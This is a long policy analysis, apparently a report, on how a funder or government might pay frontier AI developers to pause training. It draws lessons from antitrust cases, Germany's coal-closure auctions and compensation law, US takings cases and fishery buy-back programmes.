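Part of this arrangement now exists. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Besides access, a mutual auditor would need permission from several rivals to warn the others and to keep them all paused.

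Courts can rarely force a company to carry out a contract like this, so a developer might resume training and pay the damages. In the two-developer example, suppose the funder pays each developer $15 billion in six equal monthly instalments, and costs and gains also build up evenly over the six months. An honest developer breaks even each month. One that secretly trains for a month gains $3.3 billion from its advantage and collects a $2.5 billion instalment. When the funder finds out, it cancels the contract and both developers resume training. The cheat is then no worse off than before the deal, so it has earned about $5.8 billion by cheating. To deter this, the funder would have to take a forfeitable deposit of about $6 billion from each developer, or $18 billion if detection took three months.

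### Rivals that pay or absorb each other

A competitor could provide some of the money. If A stops and B continues, B gains $20 billion, so B would pay A up to that amount. A wants $50 billion to stop, so the funder would have to add $30 billion. The funder could stop both developers for the same price.

In its 2018 charter (reproduced by the policy archive ETO AGORA), OpenAI promised, without being paid, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. AGI here means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case. The clause didn't name anyone outside OpenAI to judge which projects qualified or how close they were.

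Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's current principles omit the promise. Altman wrote the same month that the answer to the lure of AGI was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds "the ring", which is hard to reconcile with helping one project finish first. A funder could still buy a promise like the old one, but it would have to specify the trigger and name someone other than the seller to decide whether it has been met.

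A merger removes a competitor without leaving its staff and chips idle. Cohere agreed in April 2026 to buy Aleph Alpha, a deal that could combine the largest Canadian and German AI start-ups, according to Cravath (2026). Deals between larger rivals have stopped short of merger. Besides renting SpaceXAI's chips, Anthropic has accepted $40 billion of investment from Google, as Cravath (2026) reported in May. These deals can reduce the number of competitors, or tie rivals' finances together, without reducing training. A funder should support a merger only if the combined company signs an agreement to keep its training well below what the two companies did separately.

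### Antitrust law and the 2026 lawsuit

A developer might pay a rival more than $20 billion to stop if it could then charge customers higher prices. American antitrust law exists partly to prevent such deals. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a drug company that had sued makers of cheaper copies for infringing its patent, then paid them to settle and stay out of the market for years. The Court held that such payments can break antitrust law even when they settle a real patent dispute. It told lower courts to judge each one on its effects and to be suspicious of large payments without a good explanation. A developer that paid a rival to stop training would have no patent dispute to cite in its defense.

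An outside funder has no monopoly profits to protect, which should help its case, but conditional contracts still carry a legal risk. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had conspired with each other, although the retailer had dealt with them separately. The toy makers had agreed to restrict sales to warehouse clubs on condition that their competitors did too. A contract under which one developer pauses only if another does would put a similar condition in writing. The case therefore gives reason to doubt the suggestion in *Coordinated Pausing* that separate agreements with a third party would avoid antitrust trouble. Alaga and Schuett, who wrote the paper, say they are not antitrust experts.

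A good motive may not help much in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies reduced the value of paid subscriptions by agreeing to slow AI development, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint dates most of the coordination to September 12, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing. The complaint also cites the July letter from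 AI employees as an early sign of coordination.

Amodei had anticipated this problem in his essay, which asked the government to mediate safety talks between laboratories, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

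SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and move it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims, according to a November 16 report (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). By early December, the court did not appear to have ruled on whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

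The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because the four executives publicly endorsed a general idea, which is not the same as promising rivals a particular rate of progress. A paid pause would leave far better evidence, since each developer would sign a document naming the limit, the dates and the rivals that also had to sign.

A pause arranged by the government would avoid much of what the plaintiffs object to. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they accept that a company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A private donor cannot grant an exemption, so it would be wise to get one from Congress before asking developers to sign anything, even if that delayed the purchase by months.

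On November 12, four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They argue that the companies endanger the public in breach of the state's unfair competition law. If they won, all five companies would have to stop at once, so none would lose ground to the other four, and nobody would have to pay them to stop. A win looks unlikely soon, but a developer that took the possibility seriously would ask for less money to pause voluntarily.

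### Would a freeze protect the leaders?

Smaller AI companies object that a freeze would make the current ranking permanent. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, thinks his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he argues that whoever has the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze begins will dominate the market. Nick Frosst of Cohere says a private slowdown would "lock in the advantage of the small number of labs" with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, expects locked-out rivals to sell themselves to the leaders or shut down.

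Payment could make this worse. The leaders would be paid for stopping, while a company with no frontier training to give up would get nothing. The leaders' freed chips would probably also lower prices, which would help customers but hurt smaller companies selling a weaker model.

But Bellamy's argument applies only to a freeze on everyone. If only runs above the present frontier had to stop, his institute could keep training and might catch up after about six months. Smaller companies might also not do better without a pause. A freeze would preserve a six-month gap, but continued racing could widen it if the leaders' models speed up the leaders' research.

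A funder can meet the objection by exempting followers, but the leaders will then charge more. A follower that keeps training is like C in the three-developer example, whose presence outside the contract doubled A's and B's price from $15 billion to $30 billion. A limit that followers could reach but not pass would cost less, because the leaders would know that nobody could overtake them. They would still want compensation for losing part of their lead.

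OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from November 30, proposes shared safety standards and also says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But OpenAI would have an interest in standards that suited its own size. An outside auditor should therefore set the limit and its end date, and the contract should let smaller developers challenge both.

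### Developers in China

The most important outsiders are in China, and an American government is unlikely to pay them. Amodei has written that a global agreement must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that breaking it would not give a country a decisive military advantage. NPR reports that Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants the American and Chinese governments to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until they can ensure that people stay in control. Chinese state media have been hostile to the American executives' plan. China Daily called it a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

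In 2023 *Coordinated Pausing* argued that fear of Chinese competition was overblown. It predicted that pauses would be too short for China to catch up meaningfully and that American export controls would keep advanced chips scarce there. It also argued that Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models because they feared punishment by the Communist Party. That last argument is now much less convincing, since Axios reports that Chinese models whose weights anyone can download are closing the gap. The American lead is perhaps four to eight months, as estimated earlier, so a six-month pause is no longer obviously too short for China to catch up.

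A contract could limit the signatories' losses by releasing them if an outside developer reached an agreed level of capability. In the three-developer example, C could not get far ahead before A and B resumed training, so A and B would each lose less than $30 billion and would accept a lower payment. The release would work best against developers who publish their models, since anyone can test those, and would not help against a secret military project. The auditor would also have to decide when an outsider had reached the agreed level, because a signatory that wanted to resume training would be tempted to overrate every new Chinese model.

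## German coal plant closures and the threat of compulsion

A buyer can get a lower price if refusing its offer would leave the seller worse off than before, and a government can ensure this by law. Germany did this when it paid owners of hard-coal power plants to stop burning coal. Owners could bid for compensation in seven auction rounds between 2020 and 2023. The maximum bid fell over the rounds, and in the later ones the government could order plants to stop burning coal without compensating their owners.

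*Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, 2022) traces the decision to pay coal plant owners to the German constitution, which strongly protects owners against expropriation. After Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power in 2011, it eventually paid the operators more than €2.4 billion in settlements. For coal, a commission that included industry, trade unions, environmental groups and the affected regions recommended compensation from the start. A July 2020 law then capped coal capacity at 30 gigawatts (GW) in 2022, 17 GW in 2030 and zero after 2038.

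### Seven rounds under a falling ceiling

In each round, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the energy regulator, announced how many megawatts (MW) of coal capacity it wanted to close. Owners submitted sealed bids with a price per MW, and each winner received the price it had asked for. From the third round on, the agency set the volume by comparing the capacity still running with the legal cap, so a plant that closed for other reasons reduced the amount the agency had to buy.

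The ceilings below come from Scott and colleagues. The results are the agency's, as reported by Clean Energy Wire (round 4) and Enerdata (rounds 5 and 6).

| Round | Ceiling (€ per MW) | Sought (MW) | Bought (MW) | Accepted bids (€ per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 165,000 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 6,047 to 150,000 |
| 2 (2021) | 155,000 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 0 to 59,000 |
| 3 (2021) | 155,000 | 2,481 | 2,133 | 0 to 155,000 |
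| 4 (2021) | 116,000 | 433 | 532 | 75,000 to 116,000 |
| 5 (2022) | 107,000 | 1,223 | 1,016 | 0 to 107,000 |
| 6 (2022) | 98,000 | 698 | 472 | 98,000 |
| 7 (2023) | 89,000 | 542 | 280 | 45,000 to 85,200 |

Four of the last five rounds attracted too few bids. The agency overshot its target in the other three rounds because it could not buy part of a plant. In the first round, it was 6 MW short of the target when it reached a 794 MW plant owned by the utility RWE, and it bought the whole plant.

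The first five auction rounds cost about €700 million, according to Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The last two added at most about €70 million, so the average price over all seven was roughly €70,000 per MW.

The falling ceiling was meant to stop owners from waiting for a better offer. Between the third and fifth rounds, it dropped by €48,000 per MW, while the deadline for closing became 19 months later. An owner who could get the ceiling in either round therefore gained by waiting only if the plant would earn more than about €30,000 per MW a year during those extra months.

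That worked until power prices soared in 2022 and many plants could earn far more by running. Frontier Economics' *How (Not) to Auction the Phase-Out of Coal* (2023) attributes the shortage of bids to payment ceilings set by law in 2020, when energy was cheap. The consultancy suggests reviewing the ceilings regularly or linking them to power prices.

A funder buying pauses from AI developers would have this problem from the beginning. A coal plant facing a final closing date has less profit to give up with each passing year, whereas the cost of halting AI training is rising. A price ceiling that fell on a fixed schedule would soon be too low for any developer to accept. The funder could tie the ceiling to an index of chip rents, although rent is only part of the cost of a pause.

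### Cheap tonnes and new power plants

When a round attracted enough bids, the agency did not simply take the lowest ones. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020) explains that it ranked each bid by

price per MW ÷ average annual CO₂ emissions per MW

Suppose the owner of a new plant that emitted 4,500 tonnes of CO₂ per MW each year bids €90,000 per MW, and the owner of an old plant that emitted 2,000 tonnes bids €50,000. (These figures are invented.) The new plant scores €20 per tonne and the old one €25, so the new plant wins despite the much higher bid.

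New plants usually emit less for each unit of electricity, but they run for more hours and so emit more per MW of capacity. Three units that had opened only in 2014 or 2015 made up about half of the capacity bought in the first round. Older plants then ran more to replace the lost output. The Hertie School's summary reports that the carbon intensity of the remaining plants rose by 2 percent during the energy crisis.

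A funder that ranked developers by price per FLOP of recent training could make the same mistake. It would buy out the most active clusters first, and the customers and researchers who used them might move to a rival. Each pause would also make continuing more profitable for the remaining developers, so they would ask for more money in the next round. Scott and colleagues describe this effect among coal plants, where closures can raise power prices and make the remaining plants more valuable.

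The agency also had to keep the electricity grid stable. It barred southern plants from the first round because the south has much of the industry and little spare generation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) describes the surcharge that replaced this ban. The agency added it to the bids of plants the grid needed, which moved them down the ranking, but winners were still paid only what they had bid. A funder could use a similar surcharge to avoid pausing a cluster that hospitals rely on.

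The auction paid each winner its own bid, so bidders who guessed the competition well earned more. RWE received €216 million for its two plants in the first round, or about €139,000 per MW, while the other nine winners averaged about €31,000 per MW. One of them was Moorburg in Hamburg, which the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall had opened in 2015. Scott and colleagues write that Vattenfall could have asked for significantly more and still won, and they suspect that the Swedish state wanted the company out of coal.

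### When refusal means closure without pay

In the first four rounds, the agency could not force any plant to close, and it carried the shortfall from the third round over to the next. From the fifth round on, it filled any shortfall by ordering the oldest plants to stop burning coal, without compensation. Since the last round, it has relied only on such orders.

This changes the smallest payment an owner should accept. Suppose closing would cost the owner *c*, and it believes that refusing the offer will lead to unpaid closure with probability *q*. By refusing, it expects to lose *q* × *c*. It should therefore accept any payment above

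(1 − *q*) × *c*

In the worked auction, pausing would cost developer B $30 billion. If B thought there was a 50 percent chance that the government would stop it anyway, it would accept $15 billion. At a 90 percent chance, it would accept $3 billion.

The German results fit this reasoning only loosely. The third and fifth rounds both drew too few bids, but compulsion applied only in the fifth. The average accepted price fell by 56 percent, from €102,799 per MW in the third round (Bundesnetzagentur, *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process*, 2021) to €45,000 in the fifth. The price ceiling fell by only 31 percent, as one would expect if owners feared being ordered to close without compensation. But different plants were bidding, and the threat did not lower the price in the sixth round. TXF's *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender* (2022) reports that the agency received a single eligible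 bid and paid the legal maximum.

Owners' expectations about later rounds seem to have mattered at least as much. In the second round, nobody won with a bid above €59,000, although the ceiling was €155,000. Scott and colleagues infer that the winners did not expect a third round. Business Recorder's *Germany awards second round of permits to close hard coal plants* adds that owners bid low because compensation would end after 2027. The agency then announced an unexpectedly large third round, and some owners won with bids at the ceiling. A government that wants low bids should therefore avoid surprising sellers with another round.

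The threat of a ban also failed to persuade the owner of one unit that was eventually banned. After the seventh round the agency was 262 MW short, and the next plant on its age list was a unit of nearly 780 MW owned by the utility EnBW. The agency banned the whole unit from burning coal, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). A winning bid at the ceiling price would have brought EnBW about €69 million. EnBW gained little extra time by not selling, because the ban takes effect 30 months after the order and the winning bidders had to stop in March 2026.

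In all, the agency bought out 41 plants totaling 10.7 GW and banned three others totaling 1.4 GW. RenewEconomy reported that one of the three belonged to Volkswagen, which intended to shut it earlier anyway.

### Plants that might have closed anyway

The agency may also have paid for closures that owners, like Volkswagen, would have made without payment. European power plants must buy a permit for each tonne of CO₂ they emit, and the price of a permit rose from about €15 in mid-2018 to €30 at the time of the first closure auction and above €80 by early 2022. Some old plants were probably losing money before the closure auctions began. Scott and colleagues estimate that keeping a coal plant available costs €30,000 to €50,000 per MW a year, so an owner who expected to win €100,000 per MW could afford to lose money for a year or two while waiting for an auction. Scott and colleagues think a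 few owners did this, though they call it a high-risk strategy.

The scheme's low cost is another reason for doubt. The Hertie School's summary gives an estimate of about 300 million tonnes of CO₂ avoided, which works out at little more than €2 per tonne. Either Germany got a bargain or the owners had little future profit to give up. Rising permit prices make the second explanation plausible, and if it is right, many of these plants would have closed soon anyway.

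When Russian gas supplies fell in 2022, a new law let plants due to close that year or the next return to the market temporarily. By January 2023, owners had declared the return of 12 units with 4,166 MW, or 40 percent of the capacity bought in the first six auction rounds, according to Frontier Economics. Those plants were evidently worth running at crisis prices, so the auctions had paid owners to give up something of value. The returns do not show that the plants would have stayed open until 2022 without the auctions, since some might have closed in 2020 or 2021.

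The German closures show that a buyer may later want to reverse its purchase. Germany had paid coal plants to stop burning coal and then needed their electricity. A government that had paid for a pause might feel the same pressure after a foreign breakthrough or a large cyberattack, and the developers would willingly resume training. The contract should specify who can end the pause early and how much of the money the developers must return if they resume.

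### Two lignite owners and a negotiated price

The German government negotiated the closure of the country's large lignite plants, which burn a softer, dirtier coal from adjacent mines, instead of holding auctions. RWE and the Czech-owned LEAG dominated the sector, and the coal commission concluded that two main sellers could not provide competition. In the 2020 law, the government promised RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

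If the deals cover about 20 GW, as the national capacity figures suggest, the owners will receive about €220,000 per MW, three times the auction average. But this comparison exaggerates the cost of bargaining, because the lignite money also pays for restoring mines and supporting workers. Nordot's *EU green-lights German government compensation for coal phase-out* reports that about €1.2 billion of LEAG's €1.75 billion is for costs after mining ends, and that the remaining €550 million depends on conditions.

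The way the government calculated the lignite payments was a more serious weakness than the total. Critics complained that it had published no formula. The European Commission, which must approve large state subsidies, accepted the hard-coal auctions but opened an investigation into the lignite deal in March 2021 because it doubted that the payments were proportionate.

RWE waited until December 2023 for the EU to approve its compensation, according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023), and LEAG waited until November 2025, according to Enerdata's *EU Commission approves €1.75bn German plan to close lignite-fire power plants* (2025). By then, a formula existed for calculating LEAG's lost profits, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* explains. The government had set the maximum payment years before it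 settled how to justify it.

RWE has since agreed to leave coal in western Germany in 2030 instead of 2038, and the approved compensation was still €2.6 billion. Perhaps higher permit prices had made the last eight years worthless to RWE. If so, the original compensation included profits RWE would never have earned, and the government could not have known that without seeing RWE's own forecasts.

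### Auction or bargaining for AI developers

With only five large developers, the market for frontier training looks more like Germany's lignite market than its hard-coal market. Germany's sixth hard-coal auction had only one eligible seller, which received the ceiling price. Without competition, the government had in effect made a fixed offer, and it learned nothing from the bidding about the seller's cost.

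An auction could still work for a smaller purchase, such as retiring a few hundred thousand chips, because the funder could buy from cloud companies, universities or smaller developers as well as the five leaders. For a full halt, the funder would do better to negotiate openly. It could publish the compensation formula before talks began and have an outside body check each developer's figures. Germany did this for lignite only after it had named the price.

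In either case, the ability to compel would strengthen the buyer's position. It would matter most against a pivotal seller.

### What compulsion would cost in the United States

Some proposals for slowing AI would need compulsion in any case. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates a worldwide halt to developing AI smarter than humans.

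The US government could implement such a rule by taking the chips or by telling their owners where and how to use them. The choice affects the cost, because the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation".

Taking the chips would clearly require payment. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop to support prices. It ruled that the government must pay for goods it takes, just as it must pay for land.

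The government can often restrict how owners use their property without compensating them. New York City stopped the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court found that the city owed no compensation, partly because the owner could still run the station profitably. In such cases, courts weigh the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action.

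A developer forbidden to train large models could still use its chips to serve customers, so it would probably lose a similar case. It would also struggle to argue that the ban was a surprise, at least if it had warned investors about pauses, as Anthropic did before its listing. A ban on all use of the chips would carry more legal risk for the government.

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms, but said that the government may generally require inspections as a condition of a licence. A law that required a licence for large training runs could therefore probably require data centre inspections too, without the government owing compensation.

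Germany had its closure law in place before it opened the first bid. The nearest American equivalent of a German closure order would be a training limit imposed without compensation, but no US law provides for one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Developers would have little reason to fear compulsion until Congress passed a law, and lawsuits over that law might last longer than a six-month halt.

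### Market value and a developer's own loss

When the government takes property, it usually owes fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The owner can't hold out for more, because a court sets the price if the two sides disagree. But that price can be far from what a pause would cost the owner.

If the government seized the chips used for research for six months, the natural measure of compensation would be their rent, which the earlier estimate put at $21 billion to $57 billion for five developers. The same estimate put the cost of a voluntary halt at $3 billion to $169 billion. In the low case, the government would pay $21 billion for a halt the developers would have accepted $3 billion for, because they could not use seized chips to earn money from customers. In the high case, the rent would leave most of their loss uncompensated, including the business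 lost to rivals.

Courts do not normally compensate owners for lost business, but they have made an exception for temporary seizures. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for customers lost during the seizure, because it could not move the business elsewhere and had to take the laundry back afterwards. A developer whose data centres the government seized for six months would surely cite this case.

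Some of the money would go to companies that do no frontier training. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the cloud companies that own the hardware would have the first claim. A developer with a true lease could claim a share, but one that had only bought computing services might get nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel received no compensation.

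Compensation also limits how far a threat can lower the price of a voluntary deal. Suppose a forced pause would cost a developer as much as a voluntary one, and a court would award it *m*. The smallest payment it should accept is then

(1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × *m*

If developer B's cost is $30 billion and a court would award $12 billion, B will not accept less than $12 billion even if the government is certain to act. If there is an even chance that the government will act, B will want $21 billion. A restriction without compensation would strengthen the government's position, if the courts upheld it.

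The government could also take over whole companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposed turning the two developers into public laboratories if investors lost confidence in them, without a "golden parachute" for executives or investors. Investors have not lost confidence so far. At the valuations used earlier, buying both companies would cost about $2.4 trillion, fourteen times the high estimate for a six-month halt by all five developers, although the public would then own two large businesses.

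A government that waited for AI developers' share prices to crash would pay much less for control of the companies. But the companies would also struggle to pay for new training runs, so the government would be buying control when the race had already slowed.

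## Fishing fleet buy-backs and a buy-back of AI chips

A government could also buy the AI companies' chips and leave the companies themselves alone. Governments have long made similar purchases in fisheries. When boats compete for a limited catch, each owner gains by getting a bigger or better-equipped boat and reaching the fish first, and the fishery ends up with far more boats than the fish can support. Governments have therefore paid owners to give up boats and licences, partly to protect the fish and partly to help fishermen in trouble. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2001), testimony by the auditor of the US Congress, counts ten American programmes since 1976, which cost about $160 million in total.

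AI developers buy chips for much the same reason that fishermen buy engines, which is to get ahead of each other. A funder who buys some of the chips reduces the stock for a while, but the remaining developers still have a reason to buy more.

### Three American programmes

The table covers three programmes. GAO's *Commercial Fisheries* (2000) describes two of them, and *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs?* (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026) examines the third in detail. Groundfish are species such as cod and haddock that live near the seabed.

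| Programme | Cost ($ million) | Boats bought | Share of the fishery removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England groundfish, 1995–98 | 24.4 | 79 | 19% of the catch |
| Bering Sea pollock, 1998 | 90.2 | 9 | 10% of the catch |
| Pacific groundfish, 2003 | 45.7 | 91 | 40% of trawlers' revenue |

Other boats began replacing the capacity bought by the New England programme almost immediately. By 1998, 62 boats with previously unused licences had started catching groundfish. Measured by length, tonnage and engine power, they had more than two-thirds of the capacity the government had bought. Former sellers who returned with other boats had replaced another 5 percent. The 62 boats were not yet using most of their capacity, and they caught only about a tenth of what the 79 bought-out boats had landed.

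Prices in that programme suggest a rough way to value chips. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that officials could buy a New England boat for about one year of its gross revenue. At the rent of $1.60 an hour used earlier, an H100-equivalent earns about $14,000 a year. By this rule, all 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five leading developers had at the end of 2025 would cost about $85 billion, and the world's 20 million would cost $280 billion. Both figures are probably too low, because rents for older chips have been rising and an owner who expects a chip to work for three more years would want more than one year's rent for it.

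### Old boats and old chips

Owners know the condition of their boats better than the buyer does, and they offer the worst ones first. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports that several programmes bought older boats that needed repair and were poor at catching fish. Many of the owners were close to retirement, so the government was paying them to leave a little sooner, often for more than they could have got elsewhere.

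The measure used to compare bids makes a large difference to how much fishing capacity a buy-back removes. If the buyer pays per tonne of boat, the owner of a boat that catches little is offered as much as the owner of a busy boat of the same size, and so has more reason to sell. *A Limited Economic Assessment of the Northeast Groundfish Fishery Buyout Program* (Kitts, Walden and Kirkley, 2003) calculated the fishing capacity of each New England boat and concluded that the buyer would have got more boats and more capacity for the same money by selecting boats on that measure.

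The Pacific programme divided each bid by the boat's average revenue in its three best years between 1998 and 2001, and bought the cheapest boats by that measure, accepting 91 of 108 bids. The sellers included the most productive fishermen in the fleet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buy the Fleet to Save Fishery*.

A funder who paid a fixed price per chip would receive the oldest chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is roughly a third as fast as the H100, so at $15,000 a chip the funder would pay about $45,000 per H100-equivalent. Paying per H100-equivalent would solve that problem, but owners would still offer chips that break down often, are in places with expensive electricity, or have connections too slow for a large training run.

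The funder could require each cluster to complete a standard training job before the sale, to check that it works. It could also score bids by how much training each cluster did before the programme was announced, although this carries the same risk of displacement as the German coal auctions.

### Idle licences and spare chips

In New England, the federal government bought fewer than 5 percent of the fishery's 1,763 licences. In 1999, owners of 796 licences caught no more than 1,000 pounds of groundfish each, and any of them could have begun fishing seriously.

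In 2002 the government bought 245 of those licences for $9.6 million, according to NOAA Fisheries (2002), the federal fisheries agency. Owners had submitted 502 bids worth $99.2 million in all, so the accepted bids averaged $39,000 and the rejected ones about $349,000. The programme targeted little-used licences, so the low prices were not a sign of failure. But it was the second purchase in the same fishery within a few years.

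Chips that serve customers can undermine a chip buy-back much as idle licences can undermine a fishing buy-back, because they can replace the capacity that was sold. Suppose a developer has 100 chips, with 50 doing research and 50 serving customers, and sells 25 of its research chips. It can move 25 chips from customers to research and train as much as before. It would lose sales, but the funder's payment would help cover the loss. A chip buy-back therefore needs to limit what the seller does with its remaining chips, or the funder may pay for a cut in service to customers instead of a cut in training.

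### Better engines and better algorithms

An owner who isn't allowed to buy a second boat can still improve the first one with new nets, electronics or a stronger engine. Fisheries economists call this effort creep. Squires, Joseph and Groves (2006), in *Buybacks in Fisheries*, warn that a successful buy-back can make effort creep worse, because the remaining boats become more profitable and their owners have more reason to invest.

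In AI, better algorithms have the same effect. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Their data end in 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

If a buy-back removes a fraction *f* of the chips and the compute needed halves every *h* months, developers get back to where they started after

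*h* × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *f*)) months

With *h* at eight, removing a quarter of the chips delays capabilities by a little over three months, removing half delays them by eight months, and removing nine-tenths delays them by about 27 months. These figures assume that nobody adds any chips. Even after the delay, capabilities are lower than they would have been without the purchase, because developers would have had both the better algorithms and all their chips. To hold capabilities level through purchases alone, the funder would have to buy about 65 percent of the remaining chips every year.

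A shortage of chips could either speed up or slow down algorithmic progress. Developers with fewer chips would work harder on efficiency, but they could run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If the second effect is larger, a buy-back would gain more time than the formula suggests. There is little evidence on which effect would be larger.

### Sellers who come back

GAO surveyed 54 of the 73 sellers in the New England programme. Nine had used the money to buy another boat and return to the same fishery. Eight of those boats caught 0.8 million pounds of groundfish in 1996 under their previous owners and 1.5 million pounds in 1998 under the new ones. Another nine sellers had become mainly lobster fishermen, although lobster was overfished too, and only six had retired.

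A chip seller could do even better, because newer chips usually give more computation per dollar. Suppose the funder pays $15,000 for an old H100-equivalent, and the seller can buy the same capacity in new chips for $10,000. If the seller spends all the money on new chips, it ends up with one and a half times the capacity it sold.

British Columbia dealt with a similar problem in its salmon fishery. An owner who wanted a larger boat had to buy a second licensed boat, and the two old boats together had to have at least the tonnage of the new one. A chip contract could likewise require a seller to retire one H100-equivalent for each one it adds. The rule would have to cover rented chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips.

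### Buying chips in order to sell them

In *Subsidies, buybacks, and sustainable fisheries* (2005), the mathematician Colin Clark and the economists Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila first studied what happens when boat owners expect a buy-back. An owner who expects the government to buy surplus boats takes less risk by adding one, so the fleet can grow before the government has bought anything.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip costs $30,000 and will earn $25,000 over its life, so nobody would buy it. Now suppose a funder might pay $40,000 for the chip after it has earned $15,000. With the buy-back, the owner would collect $55,000 in total, so the chip is worth buying if the chance of a buy-back is more than one in six. A government that talks about a generous buy-back for two years and then votes it down could therefore leave the world with more chips than if it had said nothing.

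The obvious remedy is a cut-off date. The Pacific programme used one for a related purpose. Regulators planned to give each remaining boat a fixed share of future catches. They announced that they would count only catches up to 2003, so owners had no reason to catch more fish to claim a larger share. A funder could similarly refuse to buy any chip delivered after a date that had already passed when it announced the scheme.

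A cut-off date does not help much if people expect a second buy-back with a later date. Governments find it hard to rule that out, because a new purchase may look sensible once a surplus exists. In *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative*, Clark and colleagues conclude that even fixed, tradable catch shares may not remove the problem completely. Owners may still overinvest while they wait for the shares. Developers who expected the government to hand out training permits according to chip holdings would have the same reason to stock up on chips.

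The hope of public money can also displace private efforts. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* mentions anecdotal evidence that Norwegian boat owners dropped a plan to finance their own buy-back when they learned that the government might pay. A developer willing to delay a training run for free, as Anthropic was, might hold out for payment if a government seemed about to pay for delays.

### Rules that made buy-backs last

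The Bering Sea programme went better than New England's because Congress closed the fishery to new entrants as well as buying boats. The government bought nine of the 30 factory trawlers, which catch fish and process them on board. It scrapped eight and permanently barred the ninth from American fishing. New factory trawlers could enter only as replacements. The owners of the other 21 formed a cooperative and divided the catch among themselves, so nobody gained from having a faster boat. They then withdrew four more trawlers without being paid to.

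The Pacific programme also banned the boats it bought from all future commercial fishing. Strabo and colleagues estimate that the remaining boats gained about $24 million over the next seven years, after running costs and fees. Boats in ports where few rivals had left gained almost nothing. Owners had voted to approve the fees, which went to repay a $36 million federal loan that had covered most of the purchase. The fee began at 5 percent of trawl revenue and has been 2.25 percent since January 2025, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Pacific Coast Groundfish Buyback Program*.

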